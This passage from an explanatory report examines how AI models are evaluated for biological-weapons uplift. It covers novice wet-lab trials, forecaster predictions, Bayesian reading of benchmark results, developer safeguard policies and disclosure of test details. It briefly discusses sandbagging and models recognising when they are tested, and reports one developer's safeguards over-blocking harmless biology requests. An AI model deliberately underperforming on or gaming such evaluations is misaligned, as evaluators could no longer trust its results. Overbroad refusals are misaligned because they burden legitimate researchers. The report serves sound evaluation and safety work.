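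People can also make progress without finishing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) These steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a group that gets an early lead will often keep it. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each step were a separate coin toss, when a result at least this favorable to AI would occur by chance only about once in 180,000 tries. The researchers' model accounts for this dependence by using how far each person got. Depending on the task, it gives a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped people get further.

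After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in another statistical model that also allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies within that interval, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The upper limit matches the one in the main result by coincidence.

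The ratios of 0.79 and 1.42 measure different things. The first is based on the nine people who finished the core sequence. The second is a model's prediction for a single hypothetical task, based on everything participants did. The same model's estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is above 1, even though the raw ratio is below it, because the model also uses information from people who passed some tasks and failed others. That is a sensible way to get more out of limited data, but it assumes that success on one task helps predict success on the others, and the researchers chose the model after the trial. The estimate is evidence for a modest benefit but does not establish one.

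The finishers may also have been unusual people. One core task was open only to those who had made enough progress on another. Even allowing for that, the success rates for the separate tasks imply that about two people in each group would have completed all three if success on one task were otherwise unrelated to success on the others. Four people in one group and five in the other did, which suggests that a few able people did well on everything. Although the numbers are tiny, they illustrate how the average effect of AI on novices may be a poor guide to its effect on the most capable ones.

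### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before they knew the results, these 77 people estimated how many participants in each study group would complete the core sequence.

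| | Web group | AI group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters overestimated both the novices and the AI. The virologists were the least accurate, expecting nearly a third of beginners to succeed with only the web. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's experience with former weapons scientists, some of whom also made the work sound easy at first. People with years of experience may find it hard to imagine being new to the work.

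The virologists' forecasts of how much AI would help look more accurate than the superforecasters'. The virologists' two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, close to the ratio of 1.32 that the trial's model later estimated. The superforecasters came much nearer to the actual success rates but expected AI to double the rate. These forecast ratios are rough because each divides one median by another. The differences between the groups of forecasters are also uncertain, since there were only 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in either comparison of the virologists' forecasts with everyone else's.

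The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of people without it did. That fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double their original estimate, presumably because they think the risk also depends on things other than laboratory skill.

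Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was a 7% success rate in the AI group, rising to 11% by 2030. If the web group's success rate were 5%, a trial of the same size would have almost no chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 7%. Researchers would need roughly 1,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

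The trial's result seemed to support the view that written tests miss the main obstacle. The models did very well on virology questions, yet novices who used them could not do the work. The novices may have lacked physical skill, which no text could give them, or the models' advice may not have been good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by reviewing the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks.

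They concentrated on the one core task on which the AI group had done slightly worse. Before starting the practical work, participants had to make a choice that they could work out entirely on paper or on screen. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, so it looked as though most people had known what to do but failed to do it.

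But the original analysis had counted a request as correct if it included the right items. Many people had asked for several options, including wrong ones, and some then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had made the wrong choice, and another four had chosen correctly but used a method that would not work. Of the 29 people left with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

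The new count changes where most people appear to have failed. Of the 65 who did not complete the task, 17 never requested materials, 31 went ahead with a plan that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan but did not succeed with it. The original count would have put 44 people in the last group. Bad plans were therefore a more common problem than good plans badly carried out, and a model should be most useful for planning because it involves no physical work.

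Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that 41% is an upper estimate. Some people with bad plans would probably have failed at the practical stage anyway, and people who plan well may be more careful in the laboratory. The sample is also small, with 12 successes out of 29, so the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. Even among people with a workable plan, more failed than succeeded, so hands-on difficulty remains a possible explanation.

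A bad plan also does not necessarily mean that the model gave bad advice. A participant might have ignored a correct answer, or left out details that the model needed. In the conversations, the models did often give wrong recommendations, but they also handled poorly written questions badly, so some of the failures came from both the novices' questions and the models' answers. A benchmark with expert-written questions would miss these failures.

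The counts cover only the AI group, so they cannot show whether AI users made more planning mistakes than they would have made without AI. In the trial, the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, although the AI group made its first requests sooner. The models may simply have failed to prevent mistakes that novices would have made anyway.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. As a rough upper limit, if all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would have raised the AI group's success rate on the task from 16% to 32%, well above the web group's 18%.

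That would still be only one of the three core tasks, and a person had to complete all three to count as a finisher. In one of the other two, only 18% of the AI group succeeded. Better advice might help with that task too, but the reanalysis does not test this. Even if a newer model can give better answers, novices may not ask for them or follow them, as the trials on written and computer tasks showed. The claim about 2026 models is a good reason to expect a different result from a new trial, but measuring the difference would require running one.

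### How the novices used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models at all. Four in ten never uploaded an image, even though a picture can help when an experiment goes wrong. On the one task with enough successes to check, neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success. This is weak evidence that AI was useless, because people who are struggling also tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

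Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The researchers suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which is close to what Polanyi said about learning by example. Because the web group also had YouTube, the trial measured what AI adds for people who can already watch demonstrations. AI might add more for people with only written sources, but that is not a realistic comparison.

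Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so a generally bad experience in the laboratory is unlikely to explain the AI users' disappointment.

More than half of the web group managed one core task without a teacher. There was reason to expect this task to be hard, because beginners traditionally learn the skills it involves from a mentor. The result counts against the idea that tacit knowledge is always hard to acquire, and supports the argument by Jia and colleagues that the term covers obstacles that vary widely in difficulty.

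### How close the trial came to a real attempt

The trial was in some ways easier than an attacker's work would be. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and set the tasks as separate exercises that nobody had to combine into a complete project. Passing all three core tasks therefore did not show that someone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project in one.

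Other conditions made success less likely. Participants had only eight weeks and could not study the subject outside their sessions or ask anyone for help. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, but a determined person might persist for much longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, adds in a post by one of the trial's co-authors (METR, 2026) that people may need time to learn to use AI well, and that others may build tools that make a model easier to use. METR considers it an open question whether such trials overstate or understate the effects of AI outside them.

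New models also came out faster than the trial could test them. METR counted four new leading models released while it was running. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 of 39, after most had settled into a way of working. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so repeating it for every new model would be impractical, though METR would like to see such a trial about twice a year.

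All of this concerns people with almost no training, and the trial did not directly test whether AI would help an experienced biologist. METR expects trials with experts to be considerably harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

### Other laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller pilot study whose numbers were more favourable to AI. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use only the web, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1.

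Three of the five people with AI completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers tested the final samples and confirmed success for three people in the AI group and two in the web group. Even the largest difference, three against one, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if AI had no effect. With groups this small, one group would need four more successes than the other for the result to be statistically significant.

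Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike. The procedure was easy enough for most of the web group that AI had little room to improve the results. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, with tasks so hard that almost nobody finished. A trial is most informative when some people succeed and many fail, but organisers can't be sure a task will produce that mix until they have watched a lot of beginners try it.

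Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should replace formal significance tests with detailed descriptions of how people use AI. Detailed observation revealed things that a success rate would not. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a model with vision and speech, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The text-based model that replaced it did not have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Such observations can explain why AI helps or hinders someone, but a large randomised trial is still necessary to measure how often it makes the difference between success and failure. Active Site's trial shows that the two approaches work well together, since others were able to reinterpret its main result using the conversations it saved.

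Other evidence from laboratories is sparse. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic study with eight participants. It found no evidence of uplift, but a study that small could detect only a very large effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute also studies how people use models during laboratory work and hopes to publish more of the results. Its main published figure, that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible procedure by 4.7, does not measure whether they could carry it out.

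The institute's internal findings seem more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. But the quotation does not include success rates or a comparison group. Five people in Active Site's trial completed the core sequence without AI, so the success of some novices with AI does not show that they needed it.

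Reflection, the company that makes Beam, says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. For now, reviewers still rely on results from mid-2025 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, for example, cites Active Site's trial as its evidence on laboratory tasks and calls the findings mixed.

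## What a high or low score justifies

A laboratory trial takes months, but a developer usually has to decide on a new model's safeguards within weeks, so most of these decisions depend on test scores. Ho and Berg treat a poor score as reassuring but a high score as ambiguous. An example with invented numbers shows why this makes sense, even though it can look like a double standard.

### Why a fail is more informative than a pass

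Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning it could substantially help a novice cause harm. The evaluator gives the model a hard written test. A dangerous model would pass 99% of the time, because a model that could help that much should know the answers. A harmless model would pass 60% of the time, because many models can answer hard questions without being able to help a novice complete a project.

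Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 99 of those would pass. Of the 900 harmless models, 540 would also pass. Dangerous models would therefore make up 99 of the 639 passes, or about 15.5%, and one of the 361 fails, or about 0.3%. Starting from 10%, the evaluator's estimate that a model is dangerous rises by about half after a pass and falls by a factor of about 36 after a fail.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any test. The odds that a model is dangerous, after a result, are the earlier odds multiplied by

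*P*(result | dangerous) / *P*(result | harmless).

This ratio is 0.99/0.60, or 1.65, for a pass and 0.01/0.40, or one-fortieth, for a fail. A pass can be strong evidence only if harmless models rarely pass, and a fail only if dangerous models rarely fail. The table applies the rule to other invented tests, starting from 10% each time. For the laboratory trial, a "pass" means people with the model did significantly better than people without it.

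| Invented test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard written test | 99% | 60% | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Same test, some abilities hidden | 80% | 60% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Saturated written test | 99% | 95% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Laboratory trial | 70% | 5% | 61% | 3.4% |

The row with hidden abilities shows how easily a fail can lose its value as evidence. A dangerous model might fail because it refused questions, because the evaluator used poor prompts, or because it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worries about sandbagging in the biology results for OpenAI's latest models, though more as a general concern than because of the scores. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested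 than GPT-6 Astra did. This is a reason to doubt that dangerous models would pass 99% of the time, though it does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra held anything back.

A failing result also applies only to the conditions of the test. The two pandemic experts who questioned GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI concluded that it struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. According to an account Turner quotes, OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. Their conclusion is therefore reassuring about such an attacker, but much less so about a specialist who spends weeks steering the model.

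A positive result in the laboratory trial is strong evidence, because a harmless model would seldom produce a clear benefit by luck. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a trial can easily miss a real effect. The written test is the opposite, since a low score on it is stronger evidence than a high one.

If the tests were independent, passing five like the one in the first row would raise the estimate from 10% to about 58%. But Luca Righetti of METR, a co-author of Active Site's trial, notes that many benchmark scores seem to be highly correlated across subjects. If a model passes all five tests because it is generally good at answering questions, the last four passes add little evidence.

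### When a test wears out

A test becomes saturated as ordinary models improve and more harmless ones pass. If 95% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the estimated probability that a model is harmful from 10% to only 10.4%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. A fail would still lower the estimate to about 2.2%, but fewer than one model in 20 would fail.

A test can stop being useful for a pass-or-fail decision long before it is saturated, which usually means that scores are close to the maximum. This happens once every new model scores comfortably above the threshold. In June 2025, Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the only one of the three most common public benchmarks that was not largely saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra still misses 39% of the test's questions, so the test can rank leading models. But those models all score far above the virologists' average of 22.1%,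 so a developer learns little about danger when one more model beats that average.

Score differences between models can still show whether a new model is much more capable than an older one. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology and slightly higher on human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on World Class Biology. It concluded that there had been no distinct jump in biological ability. This comparison is useful to an evaluator who already has a view about the older model, but it does not show whether either model is dangerous.

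Newer tests may not last much longer. In the test where an agent recreates a specialised biology program, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task. Scores can exceed 100% because the agent's copy can outperform the original. Matching a published program was a demanding target when SecureBio designed the test, but the best models now sometimes exceed it.

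Evaluators can write harder questions, but a model might fail those and still help a novice a great deal. Suppose a harder test lowers the pass rate to 30% for harmless models, but also to 70% for dangerous ones. A pass would raise the estimated probability that a model is dangerous to about 21%, making it more informative than a pass on the original test. But a fail would leave the estimate at about 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for the original test, so evaluators would lose most of the reassurance that made written tests useful.

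Old tests remain useful for weaker models. A small, cheap model may still fail a test that every flagship model passes, and that failure is as informative as it was for the flagship models of 2023.

### Acting once danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons. It turned on its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a step it called "precautionary and provisional".

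Anthropic's evidence was mixed. In the planning trial, people with Claude scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the web, about half of the company's fivefold threshold. Ho and Berg note that Anthropic was also unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that it relied on a probabilistic model to estimate this.

The invented numbers help explain why a developer might act on such weak evidence. A pass raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 15.5%. But if the previous model had failed the test, the developer would have put its chance at 0.3%. The new model's estimate is more than 50 times higher, mainly because the developer no longer has a failed test as evidence of safety. Anthropic's decision followed much the same logic, since Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had not reached even the most cautious thresholds.

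Whether to act also depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they cost 1 unit and would prevent half of a harm worth 100 units if the model is dangerous. They are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. Without any test, their expected benefit is 5 units, so the developer would add them. A pass on the original test raises the benefit to 7.7 units, which doesn't change that decision. A fail lowers it to 0.14 units, less than the safeguards cost, so the developer can do without them.

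Neither result on the saturated test can change the decision about safeguards. Even if the model failed, the chance that it is dangerous would be about 2.2%, still just above the 2% at which safeguards become worthwhile.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It gave GPT-5 the same classification the following month, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI was therefore applying "High" to models that might have reached the threshold, without having shown that they had.

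Such precautions can affect far more work than they need to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, in August 2026, Anthropic changed the model's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic wanted to block fewer harmless requests, but it kept the restrictions on dual-use work in areas such as virology. The change suggests that the earlier safeguards had considerably burdened biologists. It also shows that a developer can correct an overly broad precaution without dropping it.

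### Waiting for evidence of real harm

People who want evidence of a real-world effect before developers restrict a model can cite the same numbers. A model that passes still has an 84.5% chance of being harmless, in which case the safeguards burden people needlessly. If developers restrict every model that passes for the same reason, they will keep imposing those burdens without learning whether they were necessary.

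A provisional precaution based on written tests could also become permanent without some other kind of evidence. If future flagship models are at least as capable as current ones, nearly all of them will pass the tests, so no score will justify removing the safeguards. This is probably the best argument for demanding trials, and people who support precautions have reason to accept it too.

The most convincing trial would have novices carry out a harmless stand-in project from beginning to end, including finding a workspace and buying what they need. It would avoid many objections to tests of isolated tasks, but it would be slow and expensive. People would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as an alarming result, because if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, some would call that negligible and others a disaster.

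A high success rate would not necessarily justify restricting the model. If most people succeeded both with and without AI, the project would be easier than previously thought and the overall risk would be high. But the model would not be the cause, so restricting it would do little to reduce the risk.

The main problem with waiting is that a negative trial result may not lower the risk enough. One negative result from the invented laboratory trial would lower the chance of danger to 3.4%, which is still high enough to make safeguards worthwhile. A second, independent negative result would lower it to about 1%. By then, however, the developer would probably have replaced the model with a better one, and the trials might be weak evidence about the new model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 laboratory trial has already become outdated in this way.

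Demanding proof that a model is dangerous before restricting it makes more sense when the developer can reverse its decision. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can tighten the safeguards for everyone at once if it later finds a problem. It cannot do that once people have downloaded the model. The same evidence could therefore justify releasing a model through a company's service but not publishing its weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy.

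### Using trials to check the benchmarks

Developers cannot run a laboratory trial for every release, so Righetti proposed at METR that they keep testing each new model with benchmarks. A separate team would run laboratory trials about every six months and use the results to judge what the benchmark scores mean. Ho and Berg had suggested the same interval in 2025 for more thorough studies.

The release schedule makes this kind of division of labour almost unavoidable. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and planning a release. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before OpenAI released it. Even if a team had already recruited all its participants and started an eight-week trial on the first of those days, the laboratory sessions would have ended almost five weeks after the release.

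Benchmarks were easier to rely on when models did worse than experts, because a low score helped rule out danger. Righetti argues that benchmarks are no longer sufficient now that models outperform experts on most of them. Regular trials could help establish how often models that pass a written test are harmless, which evaluators now mostly have to guess.

Money is a smaller obstacle to running a trial than one might expect. Righetti compares the $1.9 million cost of Active Site's trial with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

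Evaluators can reuse a benchmark on dozens of models at little extra cost, whereas a trial needs new participants each time. Two trials a year at $1.9 million each would cost $3.8 million. Righetti replies that much of a benchmark's value came from showing that models did not beat experts, but models now seem to beat most benchmarks within months. A developer that wants that reassurance has to keep paying for new benchmarks, which narrows the difference in annual cost.

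Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so Righetti says that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. Measuring that model's effect separately is harder. If 153 people were divided among three groups instead of two, each group would have 51 people instead of about 76, and the trial would be even more likely to miss a real difference. Testing the leading models together therefore adds little to the cost of a trial, but ranking them would be expensive.

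Righetti thinks the main bottleneck is skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study. AI companies could jointly fund a permanent team, or government institutes could run the trials. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, the team could keep recruiting new participants and observe them as new models came out. That would avoid long gaps between results, but researchers would have fewer users to compare for each model.

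Active Site's trial has made future results easier to interpret, because researchers now know roughly how many novices succeed without AI. Righetti gives the example of a later trial that finds a gain of 15 percentage points. That would raise the success rate from the web group's 6.6% to about 22%, and a trial of the same size would probably detect the difference. Before Active Site's trial, people disagreed about the starting point, so they could have argued about whether 22% was high.

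One trial cannot validate a benchmark, because researchers need results for models with different scores to see whether higher scores go with more uplift. Two trials a year would provide only four results in two years, each with wide uncertainty, and participants might become better at using AI in the meantime. The proposal would be more informative if each trial also included an older model. This would cost more, but it would help to show whether a change in uplift came from the models or from users' skill.

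Righetti would let developers release models between trials only if they could strengthen the safeguards afterwards. The approach therefore suits a model like GPT-6.2 Astra better than one that anyone can download. He says it fails if the danger between trials is intolerably high or the next trial is too far away.

He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them. Companies' filters for detecting dangerous requests probably took months to develop, and using them early lets companies find and fix mistakes. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 fits that argument, though biologists had to put up with the mistakes until Anthropic fixed them.

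### What developers do now

The leading developers have combined parts of these approaches. They generally treat their best models as already able to help novices, keep the safeguards for that level of capability in place, and focus new tests on whether the models could help experts.

OpenAI divides the biology tests in its GPT-6.2 system card into tests for the High threshold, tests for the Critical threshold, and tests that are only informational. It classified both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as High. Mowshowitz reports that scores fell slightly on the High tests and improved slightly overall on the Critical tests. He doubts that the models deserve the Critical label, but he isn't confident about this.

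The small drop in scores on the High tests did not justify removing the safeguards. A failed test is reassuring when it shows that the model lacks knowledge it would need to be dangerous. A drop of a few points from a high score does not show this, and could be due to chance or a change in how the model answers.

OpenAI still uses the older tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, includes the same four written tests and four newer ones, mostly about predicting experimental results. The written tests can still reveal an unexpected drop in performance or help assess a smaller model. For a flagship model, the newer tests are more likely to affect the decision because OpenAI's models have not yet reached the thresholds on them.

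*Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, which moves further away from treating each test as pass-or-fail. The policy puts less weight on thresholds that rule a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic publishes regular reports on all its models, and if a new model is significantly more capable, the company must explain how that affects the last report.

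An overall assessment can avoid counting five correlated passes as five separate pieces of evidence. But it requires more trust, because outsiders can check whether a score exceeded a threshold more easily than they can check a judgement about many results. Anthropic made this kind of judgement when it tentatively concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds, so its assessment now focuses on whether models could replace expert researchers or speed up their work. As far as MCNAIR knows, Anthropic last introduced a new automated test for this level in May 2026. Tests of expert-level help can stop being informative in the same way as the older tests, so a company that releases a new flagship model every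 few months may need to replace them often.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels below them to give earlier warning. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, explains that a model at one of these lower levels receives an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk.

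An intermediate level of safeguards suits evidence that is suggestive but weak. If a pass raises the chance of danger only from 10% to 15.5%, the developer has little reason to go from no safeguards to the strictest ones. But an extra level needs its own threshold, so the developer still has to decide what a score means.

The new version also requires stronger security against insiders and well-funded outside groups. This matters for any developer that plans to tighten safeguards later, because it would have no control over a stolen copy. Google DeepMind does not regard its list of possible routes to harm as complete. The company said in its November 2025 *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* that it would continue to test for other ways its models could plausibly give meaningful help.

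### A simulated laboratory without a threshold

A score is hard to interpret before anyone has agreed on a threshold, as OpenAI's newest kind of biology test shows. The firm Sequitur Research ran the test as a simulated laboratory project with harmless stand-ins. GPT-6.2 Astra had to design the experiment, operate the equipment, recover from mistakes and interpret the data on its own.

According to the account Turner quotes, the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility with several resources the model could use. The test is therefore more relevant to a model working in an automated laboratory than to a novice with limited equipment. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes completing the whole process without human intervention, so this kind of test could eventually help decide whether a model has reached it.

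For now, OpenAI has no threshold for a worrying result and describes the test as exploratory. An expert baseline could be a starting point, but an expert might struggle with the simulation's software rather than the science. A threshold also depends on how often success in the simulation carries over to a real laboratory, which is hard to know without trying the same harmless project in both.

Small differences between a model's success rates in simulation and in real work could matter a lot over a long project. If a project has 12 stages and the model completes each one 95% of the time in the simulation, it would finish the whole project about 54% of the time. If real equipment and samples lowered its success rate to 85% per stage, it would finish only about 14% of the time. A simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of, so it will probably make the work look easier than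 it is.

A poor result would be more informative than a good one, provided that the model understood the controls and was trying to succeed. A model that could not plan the work or recover from mistakes in a forgiving simulation would be unlikely to manage a real laboratory alone. But it might still help a person who could take over when it got stuck, so even a clear failure would provide little reassurance about uplift.

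Running the test before setting a threshold is reasonable, since evaluators need some results to see how difficult the test is. But if OpenAI waits until a model does very well, it will choose the threshold knowing which choice would delay a release. METR recommends that companies consider in advance which trial results would require stronger safeguards, and the same advice applies to simulations.

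## How much to publish about the tests and their results

Evaluators who publish a test's questions and answers may spread the know-how they were worried about, and future models may learn the answers in training. But if evaluators keep everything private, outsiders cannot check their conclusions. Nearly all evaluators publish some details and withhold others.

### Information hazards

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished many types, including data hazards, where specific facts such as a set of instructions are dangerous, and attention hazards, where pointing out that something matters is dangerous. Repeating information that is already on the web can still create an attention hazard, because it can show someone facing thousands of papers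 which one to read.

Biologists argued publicly about how much to publish when, in late 2011, a US government advisory board recommended that two journals remove important details from two papers on dual-use research. The board changed its position a few months later after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. One difficulty was that nobody had a workable way to give the details only to the scientists who needed them. Evaluators of AI models now face the same problem.

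One argument for caution is that an evaluator can publish a withheld detail later but cannot take back a published one. The risk of a harmful disclosure also grows with the number of groups deciding. If ten groups independently learn the same dangerous fact, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. It is a good reason for evaluators to agree on shared rules, though the rules could still be too secretive.

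### What each detail is worth

The leading AI companies proposed such rules in March 2025 through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing some information, sharing some only with trusted experts and agencies, and limiting the rest to the few people who need it to act. The public tier covers the research question, the general method, the main results and the study's limitations. The trusted tier covers detailed accounts of how an attack might happen, and the most restricted tier covers private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model.

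The details of a test differ greatly in how useful they are to a reader and how dangerous they might be.

| Detail | What a reader gains | Possible risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Can judge whether the test resembles the skill it is meant to measure | Spreads know-how, draws attention to a topic, spoils the test |
| Answers | Can check whether the answer key is right | Spreads know-how, spoils the test |
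| Transcripts | Can see why a person or model failed | Spreads know-how, reveals ways around safeguards |
| Scoring rules | Knows what a percentage means | Shows which parts of a task the graders thought important |
| Thresholds | Knows whether a result was alarming | Hints at how much help would be enough |
| Sample sizes | Can estimate how much luck affected the result | None that is obvious |
| Expert baselines | Knows whether a score is high | Very little |
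| Totals | Can compare models | Draws attention to an especially capable model |

The bottom half of the table contains most of what a reader needs to interpret a score. For example, readers can interpret Claude Opus 4's result without seeing the questions. Anthropic reported that the model did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and that its predecessor did so on 18. A model with an even chance on each question would score between 11 and 22 about 95% of the time, so the drop from 18 to 17 could easily be chance. But the threshold was 27, and the model is unlikely to have missed that through bad luck alone.

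The Forum also thinks publishing human baselines is unlikely to add to the risk. It is more careful about naming models, because a report could direct people to one that gives harmful answers and has weak safeguards. Anyone can test a public model themselves, but a published comparison would save them the work.

Whether to publish questions and answers is a harder decision because they carry several risks. If the only risk were spoiling the test, an evaluator could publish a few examples with little harm. Releasing five of the Virology Capabilities Test's 322 questions could raise a model's score by at most 1.6 percentage points. But even one question could reveal hazardous know-how, so a small sample is not necessarily safe.

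Evaluators can also publish an example with the dangerous parts removed. The Forum recommends at least one such question for each benchmark, and the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a similar requirement. STREAM's invented example states roughly how long each removed passage was and places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Without the percentile, a developer could choose an unusually hard question to make the test look impressive, or an easy one to make a high score look harmless.

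Transcripts are probably the most valuable of the risky details. Rodriguez and colleagues could reinterpret Active Site's laboratory trial only because they had access to its conversations and notebooks. A public release would have let more people check their work, but those conversations also contain advice on laboratory techniques. Publishing counts of each kind of mistake is a reasonable substitute, although readers have to trust whoever did the counting.

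### Why a total may not be enough

SecureBio gives developers only overall statistics, so that they can't identify particular questions and train a model to do well on them. This protects the test but makes small differences hard to interpret.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, a difference of roughly ten questions. Suppose there were 20 questions that only one of the models got right, 15 by the newer model and five by the older one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If there were instead 100 such questions, split 55 to 45 in the newer model's favor, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The difference in scores would be the same in both cases. SecureBio could resolve the uncertainty by publishing how many questions only the newer model got right and how many only the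 older one did, without revealing which questions they were.

### The withheld findings on GPT-6.2 Astra

After two pandemic experts questioned GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published only their overall verdict, that the model struggled to come up with new threats. According to the account Turner quotes, the experts used a version without the usual safeguards and tried to get it to produce sensitive information that was not already public. Nobody outside the testing group received the details.

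OpenAI withheld the rest because specific findings could draw attention to harmful insights. This is a strong case for secrecy. A model can produce a long list of ideas, but a person without training cannot tell the good ones from the bad. If two leading specialists published their comments on the list, they would sort it for everyone. Even a list of the ideas they rejected could save an attacker time.

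But the argument applies only to what the model and the experts said about biology. The account also omits how many hours the experts spent, whether they ran the same exercise on an older model, and what result would have alarmed them. Publishing these details would help readers a good deal without helping an attacker. For example, "struggled" is much weaker evidence after two hours of casual questions than after two weeks.

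According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts also want developers to disclose more when they reach a verdict like this one, that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the results are probably less dangerous to publish. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum says, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

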